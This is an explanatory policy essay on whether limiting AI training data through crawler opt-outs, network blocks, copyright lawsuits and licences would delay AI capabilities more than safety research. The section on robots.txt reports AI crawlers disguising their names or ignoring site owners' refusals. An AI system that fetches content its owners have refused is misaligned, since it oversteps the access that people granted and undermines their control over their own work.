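# Would restricting access to training data slow AI capabilities more than AI safety research?

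## What the question asks and how to compare the two effects

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict text from many examples. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and the companies that build them have taken much of the text they train on from the public web. Many of the owners object. Some block the programs that copy their pages, while others sue or ask for money. Each of these is a data restriction, meaning a rule, refusal, price or technical block that reduces the data a developer or researcher can train on or inspect. Most supporters of data restrictions want control over their own work or a share of the profits, but some people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI support them because they hope scarcer data would slow AI down.

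When The New York Times sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2023 for training on its articles, people disagreed about whether restricting training data would slow AI development. One side argued that legislators should forbid training on copyrighted work without the owner's consent, because having less data would slow development and leave more time for work on safety and governance. The other side thinks such suits barely matter, because having slightly less text makes little difference to a developer with plenty of computing power. On this view, the threat of losing text might even speed AI up a little by turning developers towards simulated data sooner. A more worrying possibility is that a restriction would slow the safety researchers its supporters want to help, because those on small budgets often can't afford the substitutes for missing text that large developers can.

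The suit has not tested either view. By May 2026 it had more than 1,300 docket entries, and the law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend (2026) wrote in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* that it was not close to being resolved, even in the trial court.

Capabilities are what AI systems can do, measured by how well they perform on tasks. Safety research is work to make AI systems behave as their makers intend, to understand them, and to measure and reduce the harm they could do. A broad data restriction will probably slow both to some extent, so the question is about the relative slowdown, meaning how much the restriction delays capabilities compared with safety research.

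### How data enters a model

Developers build a language model in stages that use very different data. The first and largest stage is pretraining. The model starts out as a set of more or less random numbers, called parameters. The training program feeds it a huge collection of text (a corpus) and has it repeatedly predict the next token, a unit of about three quarters of an English word. After each prediction, the program adjusts the parameters to make the right token a little more likely. Most of the model's knowledge and its general command of language come from this stage. Post-training then shapes the pretrained model's behaviour and skills.

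Most developers keep their training data private, but *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives a full account of a recent family of models. The team pretrained the largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages, and four of the smaller models on 22 trillion. About 10 trillion tokens of the pretraining material were synthetic, meaning that a model had written them. In the next stage, called mid-training, the team continued the same prediction task on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including long documents and records of AI agents at work.

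Post-training, by contrast, began with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and the training program rewards good results. The team trained five versions of the model, each for a different kind of task, such as search or tool use. Each version acted in an environment, such as a search engine or a simulated user, and a checking program scored the outcome. The team then merged the five versions into one and finished by training it on about 330 billion tokens of demonstrations.

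The stages are even more unequal for Olmo 3, another open family of models. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens for pretraining, 150 billion for mid-training and 45 billion for post-training, so post-training accounts for less than 1% of the total.

A restriction on copying web pages would mostly affect pretraining, where most of those pages are used. Reinforcement learning needs tasks and a way to score the answers, and has much less use for articles. Token counts can be a poor measure of a restriction's effect, because a small, irreplaceable collection may matter more than a hundred times as much ordinary web text.

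Safety projects also start at different stages of model development. Researchers studying how a certain kind of text changes a model may have to pretrain models with and without it, while those changing the behaviour of an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) can start with a model that another developer has already pretrained. The same restriction could stall the first kind of project without affecting the second.

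### Kinds of restriction

*Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) describes a data supply chain that runs from the people who produce data, through those who collect, process or sell it, to the developers who train on it and the evaluators who test the result. Restrictions can apply almost anywhere along this chain. A website's owner can use a robots.txt file to list the pages that crawlers (programs that automatically visit and copy web pages) may visit. Obeying the file is voluntary, so some owners also block the crawlers or put up a paywall. Social media platforms can close the channels through which researchers have downloaded posts. Common Crawl, a non-profit archive from which researchers make most open training corpora, could remove pages. Courts and legislatures can bind developers directly, and developers can filter their own data.

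For the relative slowdown, though, it probably matters less who imposes a restriction than what it touches.

Blocking crawlers prevents new copies of a page but doesn't remove existing ones. A developer that crawled the page early keeps its copy, while a newcomer has to find an old archive or go without. A court or legislature could in principle order developers to delete or pay for the data they already hold, but someone would have to find out what they hold.

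The comparison also depends on whom the restriction binds. A rule for commercial users only would spare universities and non-profits, but it would still restrict the safety research done inside AI companies, which is a good deal of the total. A rule for everybody would also affect groups unequally, because a licence fee that a large company would hardly notice might equal a small laboratory's annual budget.

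Finally, a restriction can cover all content or only dangerous content, such as data that would help someone make a biological weapon. Hausenloy and colleagues discuss licences, background checks and paywalls for such datasets. A restriction this narrow might not delay AI in general, so its supporters have to justify it by the particular danger it removes. They also have to ask whether researchers who study that danger can still get the data.

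### Slowing one technology and sparing another

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the idea of holding back one line of work while sparing another in *Existential Risks* (2002). He called it differential technological development, which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make the dangerous ones less harmful. In biology, for example, this would mean promoting vaccines and antiviral drugs while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. Bostrom came to the idea partly because he thought a fully effective ban was close to impossible for a technology that promises large profits and needs neither rare materials nor big factories. The order in which technologies arrive is easier to influence, and an imperfect restriction may be enough to change it.

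Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, developed the idea for research funders and regulators. Their opening example is climate change, where low-emission technologies that arrive early reduce the harm from others. Their two conditions are that people can tell in advance which technologies raise or lower a risk, and that they can change when those technologies arrive. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. For data restrictions, the second condition looks harder to meet, because a restriction has to delay capabilities more than it delays safety research.

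The case for slowing AI is that safety work takes time, and if developers build a dangerous system before that work is ready, the result could be a catastrophe. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes for himself, makes this case in an essay on what he calls capability restraint. He acknowledges that if safe, very advanced AI could cure diseases and lower other risks, delaying it means that some people die whom it would have saved. He puts the background risk of death at about 0.75% a year for an individual, and the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1% a year. On those figures, a simple model with perfect coordination favours delay as long as each year of it cuts the risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims conflict with people's, by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks that would be easy to achieve for some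 years, though maybe not for decades. By his account, Bostrom has more recently argued that if only the interests of people now alive count, a few years is about the most that could be justified.

Both calculations depend on how fast safety research reduces the risk during the delay. Carlsmith stresses that restraint is difficult partly because it has to let research on real AI systems continue, since the extra time is meant for that research. A data restriction that gains a year but also takes away safety researchers' materials could easily be worse than no restriction.

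### An invented example

A sensible way to compare the two effects is to ask how much safety work researchers have finished by the time a given capability arrives. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the comparison.

Suppose a dangerous capability is due in 10 years and safety researchers complete 1 unit of work a year. With no restriction, they finish 10 units before the capability arrives. Now suppose a restriction makes capability progress take 20% longer and each unit of safety work take 10% longer. The capability arrives after 12 years, each unit takes 1.1 years, and the researchers finish 12 ÷ 1.1, or about 10.9 units. They complete slightly more work before the capability arrives, even though the restriction slows them down.

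If the restriction instead adds 2% to the time capabilities work takes and 30% to the time safety work takes, the capability arrives after 10.2 years and each unit of safety work takes 1.3 years. The researchers then finish only 7.8 units. The restriction delays the capability by about ten weeks, but the researchers lose more than two years' worth of work at the old pace.

In general, if the capability is due in *T* years, and the restriction stretches capability work by a fraction *c* and safety work by a fraction *s*, the number of units finished is

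*T* × (1 + *c*) ÷ (1 + *s*).

This is more than *T* whenever *c* is larger than *s*. Neither the date of the capability nor the date of the restriction changes the direction of the result, although a late restriction has a smaller effect. If the restriction in the first version starts halfway through, the researchers finish about 10.5 units instead of 10.9.

Both *c* and *s* depend on how much the work relies on the restricted data and how easily something else can replace that data. Suppose 60% of the time on a project goes into steps that need the data, and those steps take 50% longer with a substitute. The whole project then takes 30% longer (0.6 × 0.5). If either number is close to zero, the delay is too. A large developer may depend heavily on web text and still lose very little time, because it can buy or generate a replacement. A researcher who studies how rumours spread on one platform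 has no replacement for that platform's posts and may have to stop. Many safety researchers may lose no time at all, because they never needed the restricted data. Determining which of these cases is typical requires evidence about actual projects.

The arithmetic treats all safety research as interchangeable, but a restriction might leave most kinds of safety work alone and cripple one that the others can't make up for. It also treats *c* and *s* as independent, and they probably aren't. Carlsmith expects AI systems to do much of the safety research eventually, since human researchers are too few and too slow. To the extent that he is right, anything that delays capable AI also delays some of the safety work, so *s* includes part of *c*. It is hard to say how large that part is, but the overlap means that a restriction that looks barely favourable may not be favourable at all.

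### Why data is harder to control than chips

People who want governments to be able to slow AI usually look to computing power, or compute, rather than data. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons why chips suit the purpose. Large clusters are easy to detect, since 20,000 leading AI chips of that period would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Owners can stop other people from using their chips, inspectors can count and measure the hardware, and only a few firms in the world can carry out some of the manufacturing steps.

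Data has few of these properties. At four bytes per token, the whole pretraining corpus of Olmo 3 takes up 23.7 terabytes and fits on a few hard drives. Hausenloy and colleagues list the features that make data hard to restrict. Data is non-rival, meaning one developer can use a text without leaving less of it for others. It is often non-excludable, meaning that once a text is online, its owner can hardly keep people from using it. Anyone can copy data at almost no cost and move it without being noticed, and developers can increasingly generate it themselves.

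Hausenloy and colleagues still think governments should try. Human-written text is finite, and they cite estimates that developers could run out of the public stock between 2026 and 2032, which would make access to what remains a natural point of control. At the end of 2024, they judged that synthetic data could not yet replace human-written data. Less than two years later, *K2-Horizon* included 10 trillion synthetic tokens. Some of those tokens are rewrites of existing text, so they don't show that a developer could do without human writing, but the point of control now looks weaker. It is probably strongest for data that has never been public, because the owner can still choose who sees it.

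Earlier bans suggest the same conclusion. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible and expensive equipment, or when hardly anyone wants it. They tend to fail when the technology is light and easy to spread, when the incentives to get it are strong, and when many parties have a say. In the 1990s the United States tried to limit the spread of strong encryption through export controls, and largely failed because code, like training data, is so easy to move.

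Sandberg also observes that bans hamper research and commerce more than the technology itself, because researchers and businesses mostly work in the open and try to stay within the law. In his most uncomfortable example, recreational drugs, production and use remained widespread through decades of prohibition, while scientific research on the drugs fell drastically. Unlike illegal drug producers, AI companies have shareholders and legal departments, and a serious threat of liability can change what they do. But they also have money for licences and lawyers, which university groups mostly lack.

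## Websites that block AI crawlers

Website owners can restrict access to training data without a court ruling or a new law by asking AI companies' crawlers to stay away. Many have done so since 2023. Studies so far suggest that models lose little when their developers respect these requests, at least for small models.

### How robots.txt works

Most owners use robots.txt, a plain text file at a standard address on the site. The file contains groups of rules, each starting with a crawler's name and then listing which parts of the site that crawler may visit. To keep out GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, an owner writes "User-agent: GPTBot" and, on the next line, "Disallow: /", where the slash stands for the whole site. A group with an asterisk in place of the name applies to every crawler that doesn't have its own group.

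The format dates from 1994, and for most of its history search engines copied pages and sent visitors in return. AI crawlers send far fewer. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) collects figures from Cloudflare, a company whose network carries the traffic of more than a fifth of the web. In mid-2026 Google's crawlers requested about five pages for each visitor Google sent to a site, while OpenAI's requested several hundred. Anthropic's figure fell from about 4,600 in late June to below 2,000 in July. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking crawlers, so it has a commercial interest in these numbers, but such a wide gap helps explain why site owners started to object.

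A robots.txt file states what a site's owner wants but can't stop a crawler. A web server normally sends a page to whoever requests it. A crawler can ignore the file or give a false name, which the site usually can't check. In August 2025 Cloudflare reported that Perplexity, an AI search company, was fetching pages under undeclared names from sites that had disallowed its crawler. The largest developers seem to comply more often. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, cite two studies from 2025 in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed robots.txt. According to PPC Land's *Czech publishers get new robots txt shield against AI scrapers*, one of those studies, by Kim and colleagues, also found that crawlers in general comply less as the rules get stricter, and that some AI-related crawlers rarely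 check the file.

Website owners can ask Google not to use their pages for some of its AI models by disallowing "Google-Extended". No crawler has that name, and Googlebot, the search crawler, still copies the pages. The restriction therefore depends on Google keeping its promise not to use its copies for those models.

### Blocking at the network

A website owner who doesn't want to rely on crawler operators' promises can block their crawlers. Cloudflare can do this for its customers because requests pass through its network before reaching their sites. In December 2024 it launched Robotcop, a service that turns robots.txt instructions into firewall rules. In July 2025 it began testing a system that responds to a crawler's request with a price for access. It also announced that, for sites joining from 15 September 2026, it would block training crawlers by default on pages with advertising.

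Whether crawlers are allowed by default could matter more than the tools for blocking them, since most website owners seem never to have thought about particular crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 64% of the robots.txt files they collected from the million most visited websites contained only general rules for all crawlers.

Still, a firewall can only block crawlers it can identify. A developer can buy the same pages from a scraping company that disguises its requests as those of ordinary readers, or find them in an archive. Network blocks also make it harder to measure how widespread blocking is. Researchers count the rules in robots.txt files because those files are public, so their counts miss sites that block only at the network level.

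### How far blocking has spread

The first large count came from the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that traces the sources of AI training data. In 2024 it audited 14,000 websites that had supplied text to three widely used training corpora. According to Chowdhury's summary of the audit, sites with rules against AI crawlers accounted for almost none of the text in April 2023. A year later they accounted for more than 5% of the tokens, and for more than a quarter of the tokens from the most actively maintained sites. Terms of service restricted 45% of one corpus and often contradicted the same site's robots.txt. The auditors also warned that site owners reacting to commercial AI crawlers were shutting out archives and academic researchers too.

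By September 2025 about a tenth of the million most visited websites blocked each of the main training crawlers, according to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti.

| Name in robots.txt | Operator and purpose | Share of sites that block it |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI, training | 10.6% |
| CCBot | Common Crawl, public archive | 9.5% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic, training | 9.1% |
| Google-Extended | Google, use in AI models | 8.9% |
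| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI, fetching a page at a user's request | 6.5% |
| Googlebot | Google, search | 4.0% |

Blocking rates vary widely by type of site. A quarter of the thousand most visited sites blocked GPTBot, but only 4% of shopping sites did, presumably because their owners want to appear wherever customers might look. Of 3,668 news outlets, 34% blocked it. The share was 55% among outlets that the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check scores high on factual reporting and under 4% among those it scores low, so the news being withdrawn tends to be more factual than the news still open to the crawler.

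Blocking has not clearly made training corpora worse. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that highly factual news outlets supplied 0.46% of the tokens in FineWeb, a large English corpus that the company Hugging Face makes from Common Crawl, in 2020 and 0.26% in 2025. But these outlets were a tiny part of the corpus to begin with, and the share of FineWeb that an automatic grader rates as educational rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since.

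Figures for 2026 are less complete. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, read the robots.txt files of 569 young software and finance companies on 7 October 2026. Only 18, or 3.2%, blocked any training crawler. Fifteen blocked the crawler of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, 13 blocked Common Crawl's and 11 blocked GPTBot. Companies like these use their websites to attract customers, so the result is weak evidence of what publishers do. Thunderbit, which sells web-scraping software, put the share of popular sites with a policy on AI crawlers at 19% to 23% in 2026, and found about the same share among the top 100 sites as among those ranked 5,001 to 10,000. A vendor's count isn't strong evidence, but it suggests that blocking hasn't collapsed or spread to most of the web since 2025.

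### The shared signal of October 2026

Listing crawlers by name in robots.txt is tedious because new ones keep appearing, and robots.txt is only one way to opt out. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* counts at least ten technical ways for a publisher to refuse AI training, which are not always consistent with one another.

On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a simpler method. Site owners add a group to robots.txt under a shared name, "__usage_ai-training", listing the parts of the site that developers may or may not train on. Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote the specification and submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the main internet standards body. Microsoft will follow the signal from 1 February 2027 and Google aims for early 2027, according to *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*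 (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic had started work on it but had not given a date. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI describes the effort as voluntary and promises support "in the coming months".

The shared opt-out signal could lead more website owners to opt out by making it easier, but they have to add it deliberately. Sasson (2026) notes in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that no existing rules count as the signal, not even those that block every crawler. One publishers' group reads the draft as allowing AI training on sites that don't add the signal.

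The proposal's standing is also uncertain. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, explains that it is an individual draft, which anyone can submit, and that the IETF receives more than 1,000 of these a year. An IETF working group had already adopted two other drafts on the subject. But Cooper thinks the backing of four such large companies might make the signal a standard in practice, whatever the IETF decides.

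The companies' promises have gaps that matter more for the supply of data. Meta had not joined by early November. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Paul Bannister, an executive at the advertising company Raptive, complained that the four companies have not promised to stop buying pages from outside scrapers or using Common Crawl. Bannister called the signal "window dressing" but said it was still worth having.

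Website owners may also hesitate to refuse training because Google will treat that as a refusal to appear in the Gemini answers that cite web pages. There is no matching signal for search, which Cooper considers the obvious omission.

The signal concerns how a page is used, so an owner could refuse AI training and still let an archive or a sociologist copy the site. That would avoid some of the damage that the 2024 auditors described. It wouldn't help a safety researcher who wants to train a model on the page, because the signal covers all AI training and makes no exception for universities.

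### What a model loses without the blocked pages

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) measures the "data compliance gap", the difference in performance between a model trained on a whole corpus and one trained on the same corpus without the pages whose owners opted out.

Their corpus was FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb. They checked the robots.txt files of its sources as of January 2025 and removed pages from sites that disallowed the main AI crawlers, which cut 8% of the tokens. News, science and health sites lost the most pages. They then trained two 1.5-billion-parameter language models from scratch, one on the full corpus and one on the filtered corpus, using 100 billion tokens for each.

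On ten standard tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on all the data scored 42.5 on average and the compliant model scored 42.8. To test the effect of opt-outs spreading to the whole news industry, Fan and colleagues also removed every page published by 1,158 news publishers, about another 4% of the tokens, and trained a third model, which scored 42.6.

The compliant model's tiny lead comes from one test, WinoGrande, a set of puzzles with two possible answers each. It scored 57.5 against 52.2 for the full model, and guessing would give about 50. Without that test, the compliant model trails by about 0.3 points. Neither the overall lead nor this deficit means much, because Fan and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, and two runs on identical data can easily differ by this amount.

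In more detailed tests, however, the compliant model was worse at recalling facts that usually appear in tables, lists and databases, probably because many of the blocked science and medical pages present facts that way. It was also easier to fool with statements altered to make them false. Fan and colleagues suspect that newspaper articles help a model resist such statements. They found no loss, even after removing all the listed news sites, on questions about political claims and facts that change over time, where one would expect news to help most.

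Part of the explanation is that blocked text usually appears on other sites too. Fan and colleagues searched both corpora for 50-word sequences that also appear in pages from The New York Times, and found them in 0.354% of documents in the full corpus and 0.267% in the compliant corpus. The compliant corpus still contained one article about a quantum computing laboratory because a blog had copied it. For Medical Xpress, a health news site, the share fell only from 0.702% to 0.637%, because the site reprints material from universities and news agencies that other sites also carry.

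The remaining pages also cover mostly the same topics. Fan and colleagues sorted both corpora by topic and type of page and found nearly the same proportions, with slightly less news and science and slightly more personal blogging among the remaining pages. A model can learn who won an election without a particular newspaper's report, but it loses details that only that newspaper printed. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions about New York Times articles, the full model got 28.9% right and the compliant model 27.5%, where guessing would give 25%.

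### Adding the withheld pages late

Fan and colleagues ran a second experiment to simulate a developer that starts with permitted text and obtains the rest later. They took a compliant model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on another 100 billion. One version continued on compliant text alone, while others also received blocked pages from news, medical, or mathematics and science sites. They repeated the experiment on a smaller scale with a model trained on 90 billion tokens.

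Only the medical pages made a consistent difference. In the longer run, they raised the score on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical research papers, from 61.4 to 63.0, and the score on a set of public health and science questions from 44.5 to 46.9. The versions that received other kinds of pages scored between 61.2 and 61.6 on the first test and at most 45.6 on the second, so the medical gain is larger than the apparent noise. The gain was barely visible in the shorter run. The news pages didn't help with questions about Reuters articles, and the mathematics and science pages didn't help with school and college science.

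The medical sites supplied about 10 billion tokens, compared with 1.4 billion from mathematics and science sites and 1 billion from news sites. The other sites might also have helped if they had supplied more text, so it is too early to conclude that medical publishers are special.

The order in which a developer adds training data doesn't matter very much. It can train on whatever it may freely use, find out where the model is weak, and then license the missing material and add it in the last stretch of training. A publisher that refuses to license its pages therefore can't delay the whole project. A refusal from medical publishers would probably slow capabilities in one area of knowledge until they and a developer agreed on a price.

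### How far the result carries

A model of 1.5 billion parameters is tiny by current standards, and some of the tests were too hard for it. On MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, both main models scored 32.0, not far above the 25 that guessing would give. On a five-option test of common sense, they scored 20.8 and 20.2, about the 20 that guessing would give. If neither model can do a task, the comparison can't show whether the missing pages would have helped with it. Fan and colleagues say this kept them from properly testing mathematical and scientific reasoning.

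Larger models also memorize more of their training data, so they might lose more when a source is removed. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 89.8% of the New York Times questions correctly without seeing the articles, while the models that Fan and colleagues trained got about 30% at best. Some of that difference must come from better guessing, but some may reflect GPT-4o's ability to memorize details of individual articles. Fan and colleagues leave open whether the gap between models trained with and without opted-out data is the same for larger models. Apertus, a larger Swiss model whose developers respected opt-outs, can't be used to measure that gap because it has no counterpart trained on the full data.

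Another limitation is that the first experiment did not test the effect of having less text overall. It used only 100 billion tokens, while the compliant corpus still contained 4.5 trillion, so neither model came close to running out of text. The experiment therefore shows only the effect of changing the mixture. A developer that already trains on everything it can find would face both a changed mixture and a smaller supply of text.

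Finally, the opt-outs date from January 2025, and there are more now. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's sample of FineWeb-Edu pages that Common Crawl had collected before 2024, more than 20% of the tokens came from sites that by August 2025 blocked Common Crawl from those pages. The sample included only sites among the million most visited, which block more often than obscure ones, so it doesn't show that opt-outs more than doubled in seven months. But 8% is probably too low for the web of late 2026. The experiment without news sites suggests that the loss grows slowly as more owners opt out, as long as other sites carry the same reports. It can't show what would happen if those other sites opted out too.

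### Who keeps the old copies

Fan and colleagues removed pages that Common Crawl had copied with permission at the time, which hardly any developer has to do. Common Crawl checks robots.txt only when it visits a page, so copies going back to 2008 remain in its archive and in every corpus made from it. For older text, opting out therefore has an even smaller effect than the experiment found.

The timing favoured companies that started early. In August 2023, when OpenAI announced that site owners could refuse its crawler, it had already trained its flagship model of the time. The shared signal doesn't cover pages already collected either. Microsoft will apply it to pages as it crawls them, and OpenAI's announcement contains no promise to delete older copies. Courts would have to decide whether the law might require more.

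A newcomer can make up part of the difference by downloading old releases of Common Crawl. A safety researcher can do the same, and usually works with public corpora such as FineWeb-Edu anyway, which still contain the blocked pages. Neither can download the private collection of a company that crawled more of the web than Common Crawl did when almost nobody objected.

The gap between AI companies' and safety researchers' access to new web pages will grow. Website owners block Common Crawl, which serves both groups, almost as often as they block OpenAI, and some have started to block other web archives too. Companies can pay for an exception. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Le Monde let in OpenAI's crawlers under licensing agreements and blocked others. Safety researchers who need recent journalism for a training corpus have no such agreements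 and will find less of it each year.

Most safety projects probably don't need recent journalism, so the harm to them is limited. But the delay to capabilities also looks close to zero, and companies with old copies and licences are affected least. If opt-outs change who is slowed more, they more likely put researchers outside the large companies at a slight disadvantage.

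## Copyright lawsuits and paid licences

An opt-out works only if the crawler's operator respects it, but copyright owners can also sue, and a judge can order the developer to pay. So far, US judges have objected more to how some developers obtained copies of the works than to training itself.

### What copyright restricts

Copyright gives authors the exclusive right to copy their works, and a developer copies a text several times while turning it into training data. The right covers an author's wording, not the facts, but a developer usually has to copy the wording to extract the facts.

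In the United States, a developer that copied work without permission can argue fair use. Judges then consider four factors: the purpose of the copying (including whether it was commercial), the kind of work, how much of it the developer took, and the effect on the market for it. Much depends on whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of standing in for the original. No single factor decides a case, as Dorrell explains in *The AI copyright question has no easy answers*, so outcomes are hard to predict.

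Losing a copyright lawsuit can be very expensive because US law sets damages for each work. Hwang and Levine (2025), in *In the AI Race, Copyright Is the United States's Greatest Hurdle*, put these damages at $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was intentional.

### Training and piracy in the US courts

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled separately on training and on how Anthropic got its books. Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from pirate websites. It had also bought printed books in bulk, mostly second-hand, cut them apart and scanned them. Three authors sued in 2024, and Alsup ruled in June 2025. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, he found that training on the books and scanning the purchased ones were fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not, even if Anthropic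 later trained on them or paid for copies.

Alsup was inclined to go further. He called pirating otherwise available books "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the developer trains on them at once and then deletes them (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic*, 2025). But he did not decide the case on that rule, because Anthropic had kept its pirated copies.

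Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over the pirated books, and another judge gave final approval in July 2026. The Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 a book for more than 482,000 books, of which authors or publishers had claimed 91%. According to PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic settlement* (2026), the first payments are expected by 15 November 2026. The settlement covers past copying and does not license Anthropic to train on the books in future.

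Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also ruled for the developer on training in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), but for a much narrower reason. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on books from shadow libraries, which are online collections of free and often pirated copies. Chhabria thought training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in most cases, because a model can flood the market with competing books. But the authors had offered no evidence that Llama was doing this to the market for their books. The ruling covers only those thirteen authors, so others can still sue Meta with better evidence.

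Alsup had compared this kind of competition to the effect of teaching schoolchildren to write well. Chhabria rejected the comparison because one person with a language model can produce countless books with little effort. The two judges agreed that authors can't count the fees they might have charged for AI training as market harm. If they could, any developer that trained without paying would have harmed the market by definition.

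Chhabria found that Meta's use of a shadow library to get the books was potentially relevant to its defence but did not automatically defeat it. He left open whether Meta had also illegally shared books with other people while downloading them through BitTorrent, whose users usually upload pieces of a file as they download it. Meta now argues that any uploading was part of a fair use. Van der Sar's *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense* describes three related lawsuits about the same downloads. AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc* lists a hearing for 25 February 2027. The plaintiffs can't appeal the training ruling yet because Chhabria decided in July 2026 to wait until it could go to the appeals court together with other cases, according to Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc*.

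Thomson Reuters, a copyright owner, won the first US appeal on whether AI training can be fair use. Ross Intelligence, a start-up building a legal search engine, had asked to license material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, but Thomson Reuters refused, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). Ross then hired another company, which used Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that its editors write, to produce about 25,000 training memos. On 29 September 2026, in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) upheld a ruling that Ross's use of 2,243 headnotes was not fair, because Ross aimed to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

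The decision concerns Ross's system, which found passages in court opinions and wrote nothing of its own. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the trial judge had pointed out that the ruling dealt only with AI that does not generate content. The decision also does not concern piracy. A developer that trains on a specialist database to build a rival to it has more reason to worry than the developer of a general chatbot, which competes less directly with any one source.

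*New York Times v. OpenAI* is still the case that could change most. At the start of November 2026, the news publishers were waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could settle the fair use question without a trial. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, and that the US government has filed a brief supporting fair use. The publishers' best evidence may be that ChatGPT could reproduce some of the newspaper's articles almost word for word. The writers who sued in the other two chatbot cases could not show this about their books.

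### The rules in Europe and Japan

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis, unless the owner has reserved the right. For online material, owners must do this in a machine-readable form, so opt-outs like those in robots.txt may have legal force in Europe. Research organisations and cultural institutions such as libraries have a separate exception for scientific research that owners can't opt out of.

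The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs. According to its preamble, this requirement applies to any such model on the European market, wherever the developer trained it.

Japan is more permissive. Since 2019 its copyright law has let both companies and researchers copy works for data analysis, as long as the purpose is not to enjoy the work itself. Owners have no general right to opt out, but the copying must not unreasonably harm their interests. Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs gives copying a database that its owner sells for analysis as an example of such harm.

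### What licences cost a leading developer

Fortune (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day. At that rate, the *Bartz* settlement cost Anthropic eight days of revenue. The settlement was also less than 0.2% of the roughly $895 billion the company had committed to spend in the future, mostly on computing and infrastructure. The sum is still not trivial, since Anthropic also reported an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter.

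Licences for new material have cost much less. OpenAI's 2024 agreement with News Corp, one of the largest deals with a publicly known price, was worth more than $250 million over five years, according to The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns. Meta discussed spending up to $100 million on licences before it turned to shadow libraries. The following table compares these sums with Anthropic's revenue and with a hypothetical safety group's total budget of $500,000 a year.

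| Payment | Amount | Time for Anthropic to take in as much revenue | Years of the safety group's whole budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz* settlement | $1.5 billion | 8 days | 3,000 |
| Meta's discussed spending on licences | $100 million | 13 hours | 200 |
| News Corp licence, one year | $50 million | 6.5 hours | 100 |
| 1,000 books at the *Bartz* rate | $3 million | 23 minutes | 6 |

Developers pay these prices for selected material, and licensing everything would cost far more. The *Bartz* rate was $3,000 a book, or 3 cents a token for a book of 75,000 words (about 100,000 tokens). At that rate, the 15.1 trillion tokens in the pretraining corpus of the largest K2-Horizon model would cost about $450 billion. This overstates the likely price, because the $3,000 was compensation for piracy and most web pages are worth far less than a book. Still, it shows why Hwang and Levine call universal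 licensing a practical impossibility even for the richest companies. A law that required a licence for every page could slow capabilities considerably, depending on how well a model can do without most of those pages.

Damages for past copying could also hurt AI companies. If OpenAI lost and the court counted all 10.8 million works, the minimum of $750 each would come to $8.1 billion, and the *Bartz* rate to $32 billion. The maximum would be $1.6 trillion, which no AI company could pay. But the court might count far fewer works, and the parties could settle, as Anthropic did in *Bartz*.

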